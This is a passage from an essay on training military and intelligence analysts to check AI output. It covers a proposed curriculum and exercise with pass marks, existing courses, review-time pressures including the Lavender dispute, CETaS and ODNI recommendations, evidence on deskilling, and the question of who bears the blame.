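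Analysts expect a lot of the software, including the ability to sort true information from false. But drug dealers could post false advertisements to mislead the police, and an algorithm might count the advertisements as further evidence. Analysts who validate its output therefore still need to know about base rates, independent sources and unfamiliar data. Pairing gives them someone to consult, but they need this knowledge to ask the right questions.

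Pairing also depends on how an organisation is structured. Grossman and Goldman (2026) point out in *From Data to Victory* that one unit often builds a model and another uses it, and that such military units tend to work in isolation. They list poor human-machine teaming and insufficient training among the common reasons models fail in practice. Dudley and Clopper add that the bureaucracy of classified systems slows the exchange between analysts and data scientists.

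No trial has compared the three approaches, so the choice rests on argument and a few cases. Every analyst who receives AI output needs to learn Ellison's questions, because any of them may pass on an error. A smaller number should learn to build and test tools, and they will do it better alongside data scientists. Practice with a model can still help everybody else, as the workshop for French pupils suggested.

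### What each role requires

The curriculum below follows this division. It is a proposal that no agency has tested, and the pass marks are starting points.

| Role | Must be able to | Sample exercise | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysts | Answer Ellison's questions about a tool, work out how often its alerts are right, and check a statement against its sources | Accept or reject 50 statements from a model, ten of them wrong | Accepts no more than two wrong statements and rejects no more than four right ones |
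| Reviewers and supervisors | Tell whether an analyst really checked an output, and notice when a team accepts or overrules too much | Review 12 drafts, four of which rest on unchecked output, then interpret a log of overrulings | Returns at least three of the four and no more than one of the other eight, and reads the log correctly |
| Specialist analysts | Specify a tool with data scientists, test it on local data and explain the results | Retest a supplier's model on 2,000 past cases | Calculates the error rates correctly, finds a planted fault in the supplier's test, and explains both to a colleague |
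| Commanders and other recipients | Ask what a probability is based on, and decide how high it must be before they act | Question the staff in two briefings and decide what to do in each | Makes the right decision in both and defends it under questioning |

Supervisors rarely have time to repeat an analyst's checks, so they need to recognise a poor check from the analyst's notes. In one of the twelve drafts, the note might read "confirmed by a second model". The supervisor should ask what data the second model used, and return the draft if both models counted the trucks from the same data. The eight sound drafts show which supervisors send everything back.

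The log tests a different skill. Suppose it shows that analysts overruled 60 of a model's vehicle identifications, and that the model had been wrong in 36 of them. Overruling seems to have helped overall, but only in the 40 images with snow on the ground, where the model was wrong in 30. In the 20 images without snow, it was wrong in six. If all errors do equal harm, the supervisor should encourage analysts to keep questioning the model's identifications in snow and find out why they overrule it in images without snow. The supervisor should also tell them that 20 cases are too few to be certain.

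Specialists work on the model itself. In their exercise, a supplier claims that its model catches 90 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of quiet district-weeks. The trainee runs it on 2,000 local district-weeks, 40 of them with an attack, and gets these results:

| | Supplier's claim | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90% | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Quiet district-weeks flagged | 5% | 196 of 1,960 (10%) |
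| Alerts that are right, at the local base rate | 27% | 26 of 222 (12%) |

With only forty attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, about 50 to 78 per cent, but it still excludes the supplier's figure. The trainee then looks for a reason and should find that 300 of the supplier's test cases were also in the training data, a fault the instructor planted. Finally, the trainee has ten minutes to explain the results to an analyst who has not seen the data. The explanation is good enough if the analyst can then say how far to trust an alert from this model.

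Commanders have to decide what action a probability justifies, but they don't need to do the calculations themselves. In their exercise, an ambush would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a convoy for a day, so the delay is worthwhile when the chance of an ambush is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. In one briefing, the staff report an alert with a 15 per cent chance of being right, and report nothing that would change that figure. In the other, two models have raised alerts, but the commander learns by asking questions that both used the same data and that an analyst has good reasons for estimating the chance at 3 per cent.

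The commander should delay the first convoy and send the second. Anyone who always delays will fail, and so will anyone who counts the two models as two pieces of evidence. Exercises like this also help ministers' staff and other readers. In one of Dorton's incidents, the readers had become attached to a tool's number before the analysts reported.

### Fifty statements

The exercise for all analysts uses a past border crisis. The instructor collects 50 statements that a model produced about it and whose truth the agency has since established. Forty are right. The other ten contain planted errors, copied from mistakes that the agency has found in its own tools:

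- Three statements cite a report that doesn't support them.
- Three leave out or deny something that a report in the file mentions.
- Two count one source as two.
- Two come from detection software working on images unlike those in its training data.

Ten of the 40 correct statements should be surprising or clumsily written, so that they look doubtful. Otherwise, a trainee could do well by rejecting whatever seems odd.

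All the statements concern facts, such as whether a brigade had moved. Instructors should test forecasting separately and score it over many questions.

Each trainee receives the statements, the reports and images behind them, the model card and the model's record on similar work. They have three hours, or about three and a half minutes for each statement, so they have to decide which ones deserve a thorough check. They don't know how many errors there are, and instructors should vary the number between classes. Five of the cases could look like this:

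| The model's statement | What a careful trainee finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources report that the brigade has left its barracks. | Both reports come from the same railway worker. | Reject |
| Six rocket launchers are parked at the airfield. | The model card lists only summer images. Under the snow, two of the six objects are fuel trucks. | Reject |
| None of the reports mentions fuel deliveries. | Report 9 describes one. | Reject |
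| The army has closed the main bridge to its own convoys. | This is odd during a build-up, but an image and an engineer's report both confirm it. | Accept |
| Tanks of the brigade, they are 40 in number. | The wording is poor, but the cited report gives the same number. | Accept |

For each rejected statement, the trainee also writes down the reason and a corrected version. The instructor marks these separately, because people who rightly reject an answer often replace it with another wrong one, as the Estonian pupils did.

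The main score has two parts, the number of wrong statements accepted and the number of right ones rejected. Here are results for three invented trainees, along with two simple strategies for comparison:

| | Wrong accepted (of 10) | Right rejected (of 40) | Correct decisions (of 50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 3 | 45 | Pass |
| Elias | 1 | 12 | 37 | Fail |
| Farah | 6 | 1 | 43 | Fail |
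| Accepting everything | 10 | 0 | 40 | Fail |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 40 | 10 | Fail |

A single mark would hide what Elias and Farah need to learn. Farah made 43 correct decisions, or 86 per cent, which would pass most examinations, but she missed more than half of the errors. She probably needs practice in opening sources. Elias caught nine of the ten errors and may think he did well. But he also rejected 12 accurate statements, so he made fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted everything unread would have. His instructor should go through those 12 with him.

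The limits of two and four reflect a judgment about which error does more harm. An agency that would suffer more from a wrong statement than from the loss of a correct one could lower the first limit and raise the second. It should set both limits before the course begins.

A fifth of the statements in the test are wrong, which is probably more than in the output of an agency's better tools. In the earlier example, a check found 6 per cent of a model's citations wrong. At that rate, 50 statements would contain only three errors, too few to show whether a trainee can find them. After the test, instructors should tell trainees that the error rate was higher than they should expect at work.

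Even ten errors give only a rough measure of a trainee, so an agency shouldn't end anyone's career over a single score. A trainee who would accept 20 per cent of wrong statements in the long run will exceed the limit of two accepted errors about one time in three, by bad luck, while one who would accept 40 per cent will stay within the limit about one time in six. Adding a second set of cases, for a total of 20 errors and a limit of five, reduces the chance of failing the better trainee to about one in five and of passing the weaker one to about one in eight.

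The same exercise can test the course. The agency randomly chooses half of the class to do the exercise before the teaching and has the other half do it afterwards. Comparing the two groups on both parts of the score helps to show whether the course taught analysts to tell sound model output from faulty output or only made them more suspicious of all of it. Repeating the exercise with new cases after three months would show how much the analysts had retained.

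### From entry training to war college

More than fifty states, including Britain, have already promised training of this kind by supporting the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They agreed to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do, to make sound judgements about using it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not set minimum training hours or require a test.

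A government could claim to have kept this promise with a course that only teaches people to operate AI tools. Students on such a course might finish by building a working chatbot, while a course on judging a model would produce a record of which answers the students accepted and whether those answers were right. Many of the courses that armed forces described in 2025 and 2026 focus more on using models than on judging them.

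New analysts should learn to judge output during entry training, before they pick up a unit's habits. The US Military Academy does some of this for future officers. All cadets from the Class of 2029 onwards take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI, in their first year (West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In a later core course, CY305, they work on projects with generative AI. Cadets who don't major in engineering can add a sequence in programming, data engineering and building AI models, and the academy also offers a minor in AI.

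West Point lists critical thinking and ethics among the aims, but the core skills it names for AI105 and CY305 are program design, software construction and problem-solving with AI. The academy's AI Task Force still lists defining what cadets should know about AI when they graduate among its priorities. Cadets did better than the public in the aircraft experiment, but AI105 can't be the reason, because they took that test in May 2025, before the Class of 2029 arrived.

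Intelligence agencies can ask for some of this knowledge when they recruit. Novelly (2026) reports in *Want to join NGA?* that the NGA wants new staff to bring AI skills and is giving its current workers new training. The agency would learn more about applicants from a short test of judgement than from a list of the tools they have used.

After entry training, analysts need a refresher whenever their unit changes a model. An analyst who has learned that the old version miscounts vehicles in snow may keep checking for that error and miss a different one in the new version. A refresher could take a morning. The people who run the model would explain what had changed, and analysts would then judge about 20 outputs from the new version, including some that testers had found to be wrong.

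Two American courses already reach people in or near their units. Faculty from the US Army War College taught a two-day course called AI 201 to members of the Pennsylvania Army National Guard in February 2026. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes teaching on which parts of a task AI can handle and which parts people should do without it. Kelly Ihme, an assistant professor at the War College, said the course was less about tools than about how to think through a problem and decide whether AI would help. This comes closer to teaching students to judge AI than most courses do, although she also urged them to make a habit of using it.

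The Army's two-week Advanced Builder Course, held at Fort Leavenworth in July 2026, taught soldiers and civilians to connect language models to operational data. Students said this could cut the time needed to find information from hours to seconds (EIN Presswire, *Advance Builder Course boosts Soldiers’ data skills, strengthens operational readiness*, 2026), but a commander would also want to know how often the information was right.

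The Army has created a separate career field, 49B, for AI and machine-learning officers and planned to select the first ones from January 2026 (U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*). These officers could do for analysts what the two borrowed data scientists did in SABLE SPEAR, if units post them close enough to analysts to work with them. Vincent (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon has also made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (*Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

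Officers reach staff college when they are about to supervise other people's work, so it is a good place to teach the review exercise and how to choose thresholds. The college at Fort Leavenworth introduced its AI Basics elective in the 2026 academic year. Students learn how developers build and train language models, then build AI agents to solve problems for their next units. Nearly two-thirds of the students had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. The instructors expect them to spread the skill through the force, so any bad habits they picked up would spread too.

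Hours, enrolment and results are available for some of these courses:

| Course | Length | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point, AI105 | Not given | All first-year cadets, from the Class of 2029 | None given |
| AI 201 | 2 days | Soldiers and civilians of the Pennsylvania Army National Guard | Favourable comments from a participant |
| Advanced Builder Course | 2 weeks | Soldiers and Army civilians | "High absorption" in daily reviews with students |
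| Staff college, AI Basics | 48 hours | 130 students from several services and countries | All 130 completed the course and an AI agent |

These results show that people finished the courses and liked them, but not whether anybody became better at telling right output from wrong. The staff college could easily find out by having students test one another's agents on questions with known answers, including some that the agent gets wrong.

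Senior officers at war college are preparing to command large organisations or advise governments. They need the commanders' exercise, but they also need to decide who is accountable for a judgement that a model helped to write. A written essay is a weak test of this if a model can write it. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes MilBench, a pilot that tested AI on the college's oral examination, in which faculty members ask unplanned follow-up questions. Its findings raise the question of what military schools' assessments measure if AI can pass them.

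According to the article, AI does not replicate the judgement a military officer needs, and commercial systems failed in war games at abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Later systems may do better, but oral examinations would still be useful because an officer who has to answer in person can't pass the questions to a model. Examiners could ask why the officer accepted one output and rejected another, then change a fact and ask what follows.

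A RAND Corporation report recommends that the US Air Force treat AI as a matter of readiness in critical career fields and use "stackable certificates", short qualifications that people add to over time, to modernise professional military education (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). Such certificates would connect the stages of the curriculum above. An analyst could earn one at entry and another on becoming a supervisor, provided that each depends on a test of judgement and expires when the tools have changed enough. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Defense Department to develop AI talent and create centres for AI research and talent at senior military colleges, according to War on the Rocks.

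Allied officers benefit from some American teaching, since the AI Basics elective included international students. In Britain, Dstl published an introduction to AI and machine learning for non-specialists in 2019, known as the Biscuit Book. Ellison used it when he drew up his questions. He also adopts the Ministry of Defence's aim of turning "AI-aware" analysts into "AI-enabled" ones. The ministry would need to define what an AI-enabled analyst can do, and test for it, to know when an analyst had made that change.

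## What training cannot fix: time, standards and the loss of skill

The fifty-statement exercise gives trainees about three and a half minutes per statement and every source they need. An analyst at work may have less time and fewer sources, and no course can make up for that.

### How long each alert gets

Suppose detection software flags 1,200 satellite images a day that may show military vehicles outside their bases. If ten analysts each have six hours a day to review them, they can spend an average of three minutes on each image.

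Three minutes is enough to look at an image and confirm its date and location. The checks on the flagged farming district take much longer because they involve rerunning the model, finding a second image and asking a specialist on the country. If a full check takes 45 minutes, the team could spend one minute on each of the 1,200 images and then check 53 of them fully. Checking them all fully would take 150 analysts.

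The agency could hire more people or raise the threshold for an alert. If the software has the same error rates as the invented warning model, these are the results:

| | Alerts a day | Alerts that are right | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts, current threshold | 1,200 | 185 | 3 |
| Twenty analysts, current threshold | 1,200 | 185 | 6 |
| Ten analysts, higher threshold | 326 | 123 | 11 |

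The higher threshold gives analysts nearly four times as long per image, but 62 real sightings a day no longer reach them. Analysts also have less than the average time per image during the busiest hours. If half of the 1,200 images arrive within two hours of a satellite pass and the analysts have to clear them in that time, they have two minutes for each.

Analysts could check AI output in the time that AI saves them on other tasks. CETaS cites an American estimate from 2019 that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year. Assuming 220 eight-hour working days a year, that is about 98 minutes a day, enough for two full checks. But managers may ask for more reports instead, and CETaS warns that checking AI output by hand can use up the time the AI saved.

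The pressure to skip checks grows as other steps get faster. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion article, says an analyst can receive a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for colleagues to validate them. It also says AI supported strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in a 38-day American air campaign against Iran, which averages one target every 4.2 minutes around the clock. With one reviewer on duty at a time, each target would get about four minutes of review, and with 50 it would get three and a half hours. The pace alone therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, especially as planners may have prepared many of them before the campaign.

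### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had approved this use of the system after a check of several hundred of its selections found about 90 per cent correct.

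The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does. Both could be accurate about review time, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Records of when reviewers opened and closed each file could help settle how long reviews took, but neither side has published any.

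If the officers are right, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. At the error rate they gave, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, some with only a loose connection to militant groups and others with none. Confirming that a target is a man would catch few of these mistakes, even if the reviewer knew a lot about false alarms.

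An agency can prevent a similar dispute by recording how long each review takes and which sources the reviewer opens. A long review can still be careless, but 20 seconds is too short to trace a source.

### What senior officials ask about AI

In 2023, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, asked CETaS how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to senior decision-makers. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and assessment staff. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using the output of an invented but technically plausible classification model.

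The officials generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to establish its cause. They thought its output could justify an investigation, but that high-stakes action required other supporting evidence. Their caution about causes is sensible, since a model can use army checkpoints to predict attacks without showing that the checkpoints cause them. But software can also misidentify things, as it did with the fuel trucks under the snow.

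Officials examined the AI output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. A few asked how developers had trained and tested the model. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

The exercise shows what officials ask for, but not whether the answers would help them tell right output from wrong. CETaS also acknowledges that they may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. It made six recommendations:

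| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Guidance on uncertainty | The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets standard terms for AI's limitations and decides when readers must know that analysts used AI |
| Layered detail | Everyone can understand the main report, and technical information is available on request |
| Training needs analysis | The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy works out what new and existing analysts need to learn |
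| Training for decision-makers | Ministers, officials and their staff learn the basics of AI and how agencies test it |
| Expert briefings | Specialists offer a short, optional briefing just before a high-stakes meeting |
| Accreditation | AI systems meet minimum requirements, and each organisation approves them for particular problems |

It is not publicly clear how many of these the British government has carried out.

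Layered detail suits the mixed group in the exercise, because a minister can read one paragraph while a scientific adviser reads the annex. An optional briefing could help the officials who felt left out, but those who need it most may not attend. CETaS suggests that briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers get used to AI. This seems too optimistic, because people can get comfortable with a model without learning how often it is wrong, and the next version may make different mistakes.

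CETaS found that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems. CETaS proposed a two-level accreditation scheme that would fill this gap. A central programme would check that a system is robust, secure and transparent, and that its developers have recorded its biases. The organisation using the system would then decide whether it suits a specific problem.

Both levels could approve the warning model in August, and a ceasefire in September could then make its error rates out of date. CETaS cites research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time. Accreditation should therefore expire, and a major change such as a ceasefire should trigger a new test. Agencies also need to tell analysts what the approval covers, because official approval could lead them to rely more on a model even if it is no more accurate. When Kahn, Horowitz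 and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, the cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate than the other adviser.

CETaS also proposes that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose the words for likelihood and confidence. A single rating would be easy to read, but it could mislead analysts by hiding the figure they need. The invented warning model classified 95 per cent of district-weeks correctly, but only 15 per cent of its alerts were right, and an analyst who has received an alert needs the second figure.

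### Sourcing, labels and confidence

Decision-makers delegate work to analysts, and an analyst who uses a model delegates part of it again. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires American intelligence agencies to tell people who receive their data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for example with a watermark. Agencies can withhold this information to protect operations, sources, methods or security.

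The people CETaS consulted were more cautious about labels. They generally thought that most finished reports need only include a statement that analysts had used AI, because the analyst is responsible for considering its limitations. One worried that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. Labels will also become less informative as AI spreads. If the CIA installs AI co-workers on all its analytic platforms, most reports may carry the same watermark, whether a model corrected the spelling or wrote the main judgement.

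ODNI's directive also requires agencies to register their models, audit them and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject a model's findings, and they remain accountable for the analysis. But the directive sets no minimum review time, so an analyst with three minutes has the authority to reject a finding but not enough time to tell whether it is wrong. Most of the directive's rules also don't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public.

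A separate ODNI standard, from December 2024, covers citations in work based on open sources. It explains how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models and generative AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. Federal News Network reports that the standard is unclassified, so universities can use it to train future officers.

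Other proposals would change the analytic standards. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2024), McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, examines what a generative tool must do to help analysts meet two of the nine tradecraft rules. The first requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that wrote only that the suspect "drove evasively" would replace the facts with an interpretation. It should quote the facts, cite the report and explain separately why they might suggest an attempt to shake off surveillance. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its finding.

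The second rule is that a tool should give plausible alternative hypotheses and the reasons each is weaker than its main judgement. McMahon's criteria are specific enough to test, but he reports no results from testing a tool against them.

McMahon also proposes adding a paragraph to ODNI's analytic standards that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their own independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would make responsibility clear, but an analyst who has already read the model's draft may find it hard to say which parts of the judgement are independent. The paragraph also wouldn't cover an alert from the warning model, which is not generative AI. He further recommends a standing working group on AI and the standards, and a pre-mortem exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works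 out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

The Cipher Brief's 2026 *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recommends extending sourcing rules to cover the data an AI tool received, the prompts analysts used and their reasons for choosing a model. It also recommends that dashboards and graphics show uncertainty, because a polished image can make weak intelligence look certain.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that every judgement carry a record, which nobody can alter later, of its source, what the software did and what the analyst decided. An agency could then score each judgement against events and trace a mistake to a particular step. The writers are building such a system, so they have an interest in the idea, and they admit they have yet to prove it over a long period. They also warn against treating a model's account of its own reasoning as reliable.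 A log of prompts and sources is therefore better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards.

Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about agencies moving too slowly. His paper *Software-Defined Intelligence*, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that they risk becoming obsolete unless they change their processes and policies to keep up with demand. Making analysts write detailed records by hand could add to the delays he fears. Software could record the model's version, the prompt and the documents an analyst opened, so the analyst would only have to write down the decision and the reason.

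A reader needs much less than the full record. In the harvest example, the report could say: "There is almost no chance of a rebel attack in the district this week. A warning model flagged the district, but images show the trucks that triggered the alert were queuing at a grain mill." The model's version, score and past results could go in an annex.

Before the ceasefire, the 15 per cent chance attached to an ordinary alert was based on 10,000 district-weeks from similar conditions. Afterwards, 15 per cent might still be the best estimate if an analyst had nothing else to go on, but the evidence for it would be much weaker. The analyst should then report the same likelihood with lower confidence and give the ceasefire as the reason.

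### Where the next experts would come from

Even with better records, somebody still has to recognise mistakes. The specialist who knew about the October harvest had seen similar traffic in earlier years. New analysts gain this kind of knowledge partly by sorting, reading and summarising reports, the work agencies are most eager to give to models. They also learn when senior colleagues correct their drafts, and they may learn less from those corrections if a model wrote the draft.

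AI could cause experienced people to lose skills and prevent newcomers from acquiring them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for the first problem at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

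Before they started using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they again worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also performed many more examinations in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more adenomas.

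The study is most relevant to imagery analysts, who also search pictures for small signs and may have to work without software. It is much weaker evidence about analysts who weigh reports and write judgements. If the software did cause the fall, though, experienced people can lose some of their skill within months.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, also published in 2025. The participants described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The participants rated their own thinking, and the survey can't show what caused the difference. Thinking less about a task that a tool does well may be a reasonable way to save effort. McMahon cites earlier studies in which some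 knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own, and warns that this could be catastrophic in intelligence work.

The best evidence about new skills comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper by Shen and Tamkin. They randomly assigned 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had worked without the assistant averaged 67 per cent and those who had used it averaged 50 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to challenge a model. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

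Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the test than those who mostly had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated from the start. The experiment also covered only one short programming task and tested people straight away. Analysts learn about a country over years, and a model might speed this up by explaining unfamiliar terms or finding old reports. No study has yet followed new analysts long enough to find out.

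Agencies may not notice a loss of skill for a long time, because their senior analysts learned the work before language models existed. By the time those analysts retire, their successors may have spent their whole careers correcting drafts written by models.

As a precaution, a unit could keep writing some summaries by hand. Suppose it produces 40 a month, and each takes six hours by hand or two hours with a model's draft and careful checks. Writing four of them by hand would raise the monthly total from 80 hours to 96. The unit could then run the model on the same reports and compare the summaries to see what the model omits. Nobody has tested whether four a month is enough to build or preserve the skill, but the comparison would be useful even if it isn't.

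### Who gets the blame

Even an analyst with enough time and skill may pass on an output that should have been rejected, because rejecting it could be worse for the analyst's career. If an analyst dismisses an alert and an attack follows, investigators will find the written warning and the name of the analyst who dismissed it. If the analyst passes on a false alert, the developers, the agency that bought the model and everyone else who accepted it share the responsibility. Correctly dismissing an alert rarely leads to promotion, because nothing happens afterwards.

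Suppose again that a missed attack does as much harm as 20 false alarms. The agency then wants analysts to dismiss only alerts with less than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5 per cent) of being right. But an analyst who expects 100 times as much blame for a missed attack as for a false alarm is safer forwarding any alert with more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 1 per cent). That analyst would send the commander the harvest alert, which has a 3 per cent chance of being right, although the agency would be better off if the analyst dismissed it.

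The opposite can happen in a unit where the commander complains about every false alarm and missed attacks come to light months later. An analyst who expects equal blame for a false alarm and a missed attack is safer dismissing any alert with less than a 50 per cent chance of an attack. The agency would want to see an ordinary alert from before the ceasefire, which had a 15 per cent chance of an attack, but this analyst would dismiss it. Training analysts to estimate the probability correctly won't solve either problem, because both analysts may already know it.

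The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. An analyst who must approve 1,200 images a day could easily become one. ODNI's rule that staff remain accountable is reasonable when they have the time and information to check a model, but without these it mainly determines who gets the blame.

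Agencies can reduce the problem by judging a decision on what the analyst knew at the time. Reviewers should examine a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs, including those that turned out well. Otherwise they will see mostly failures, and analysts will learn to avoid whichever decision preceded the most recent failure. Reviewers should also check how much time the analyst had. If a proper check takes 45 minutes and the analyst had three, reviewers should question the person who set the workload.
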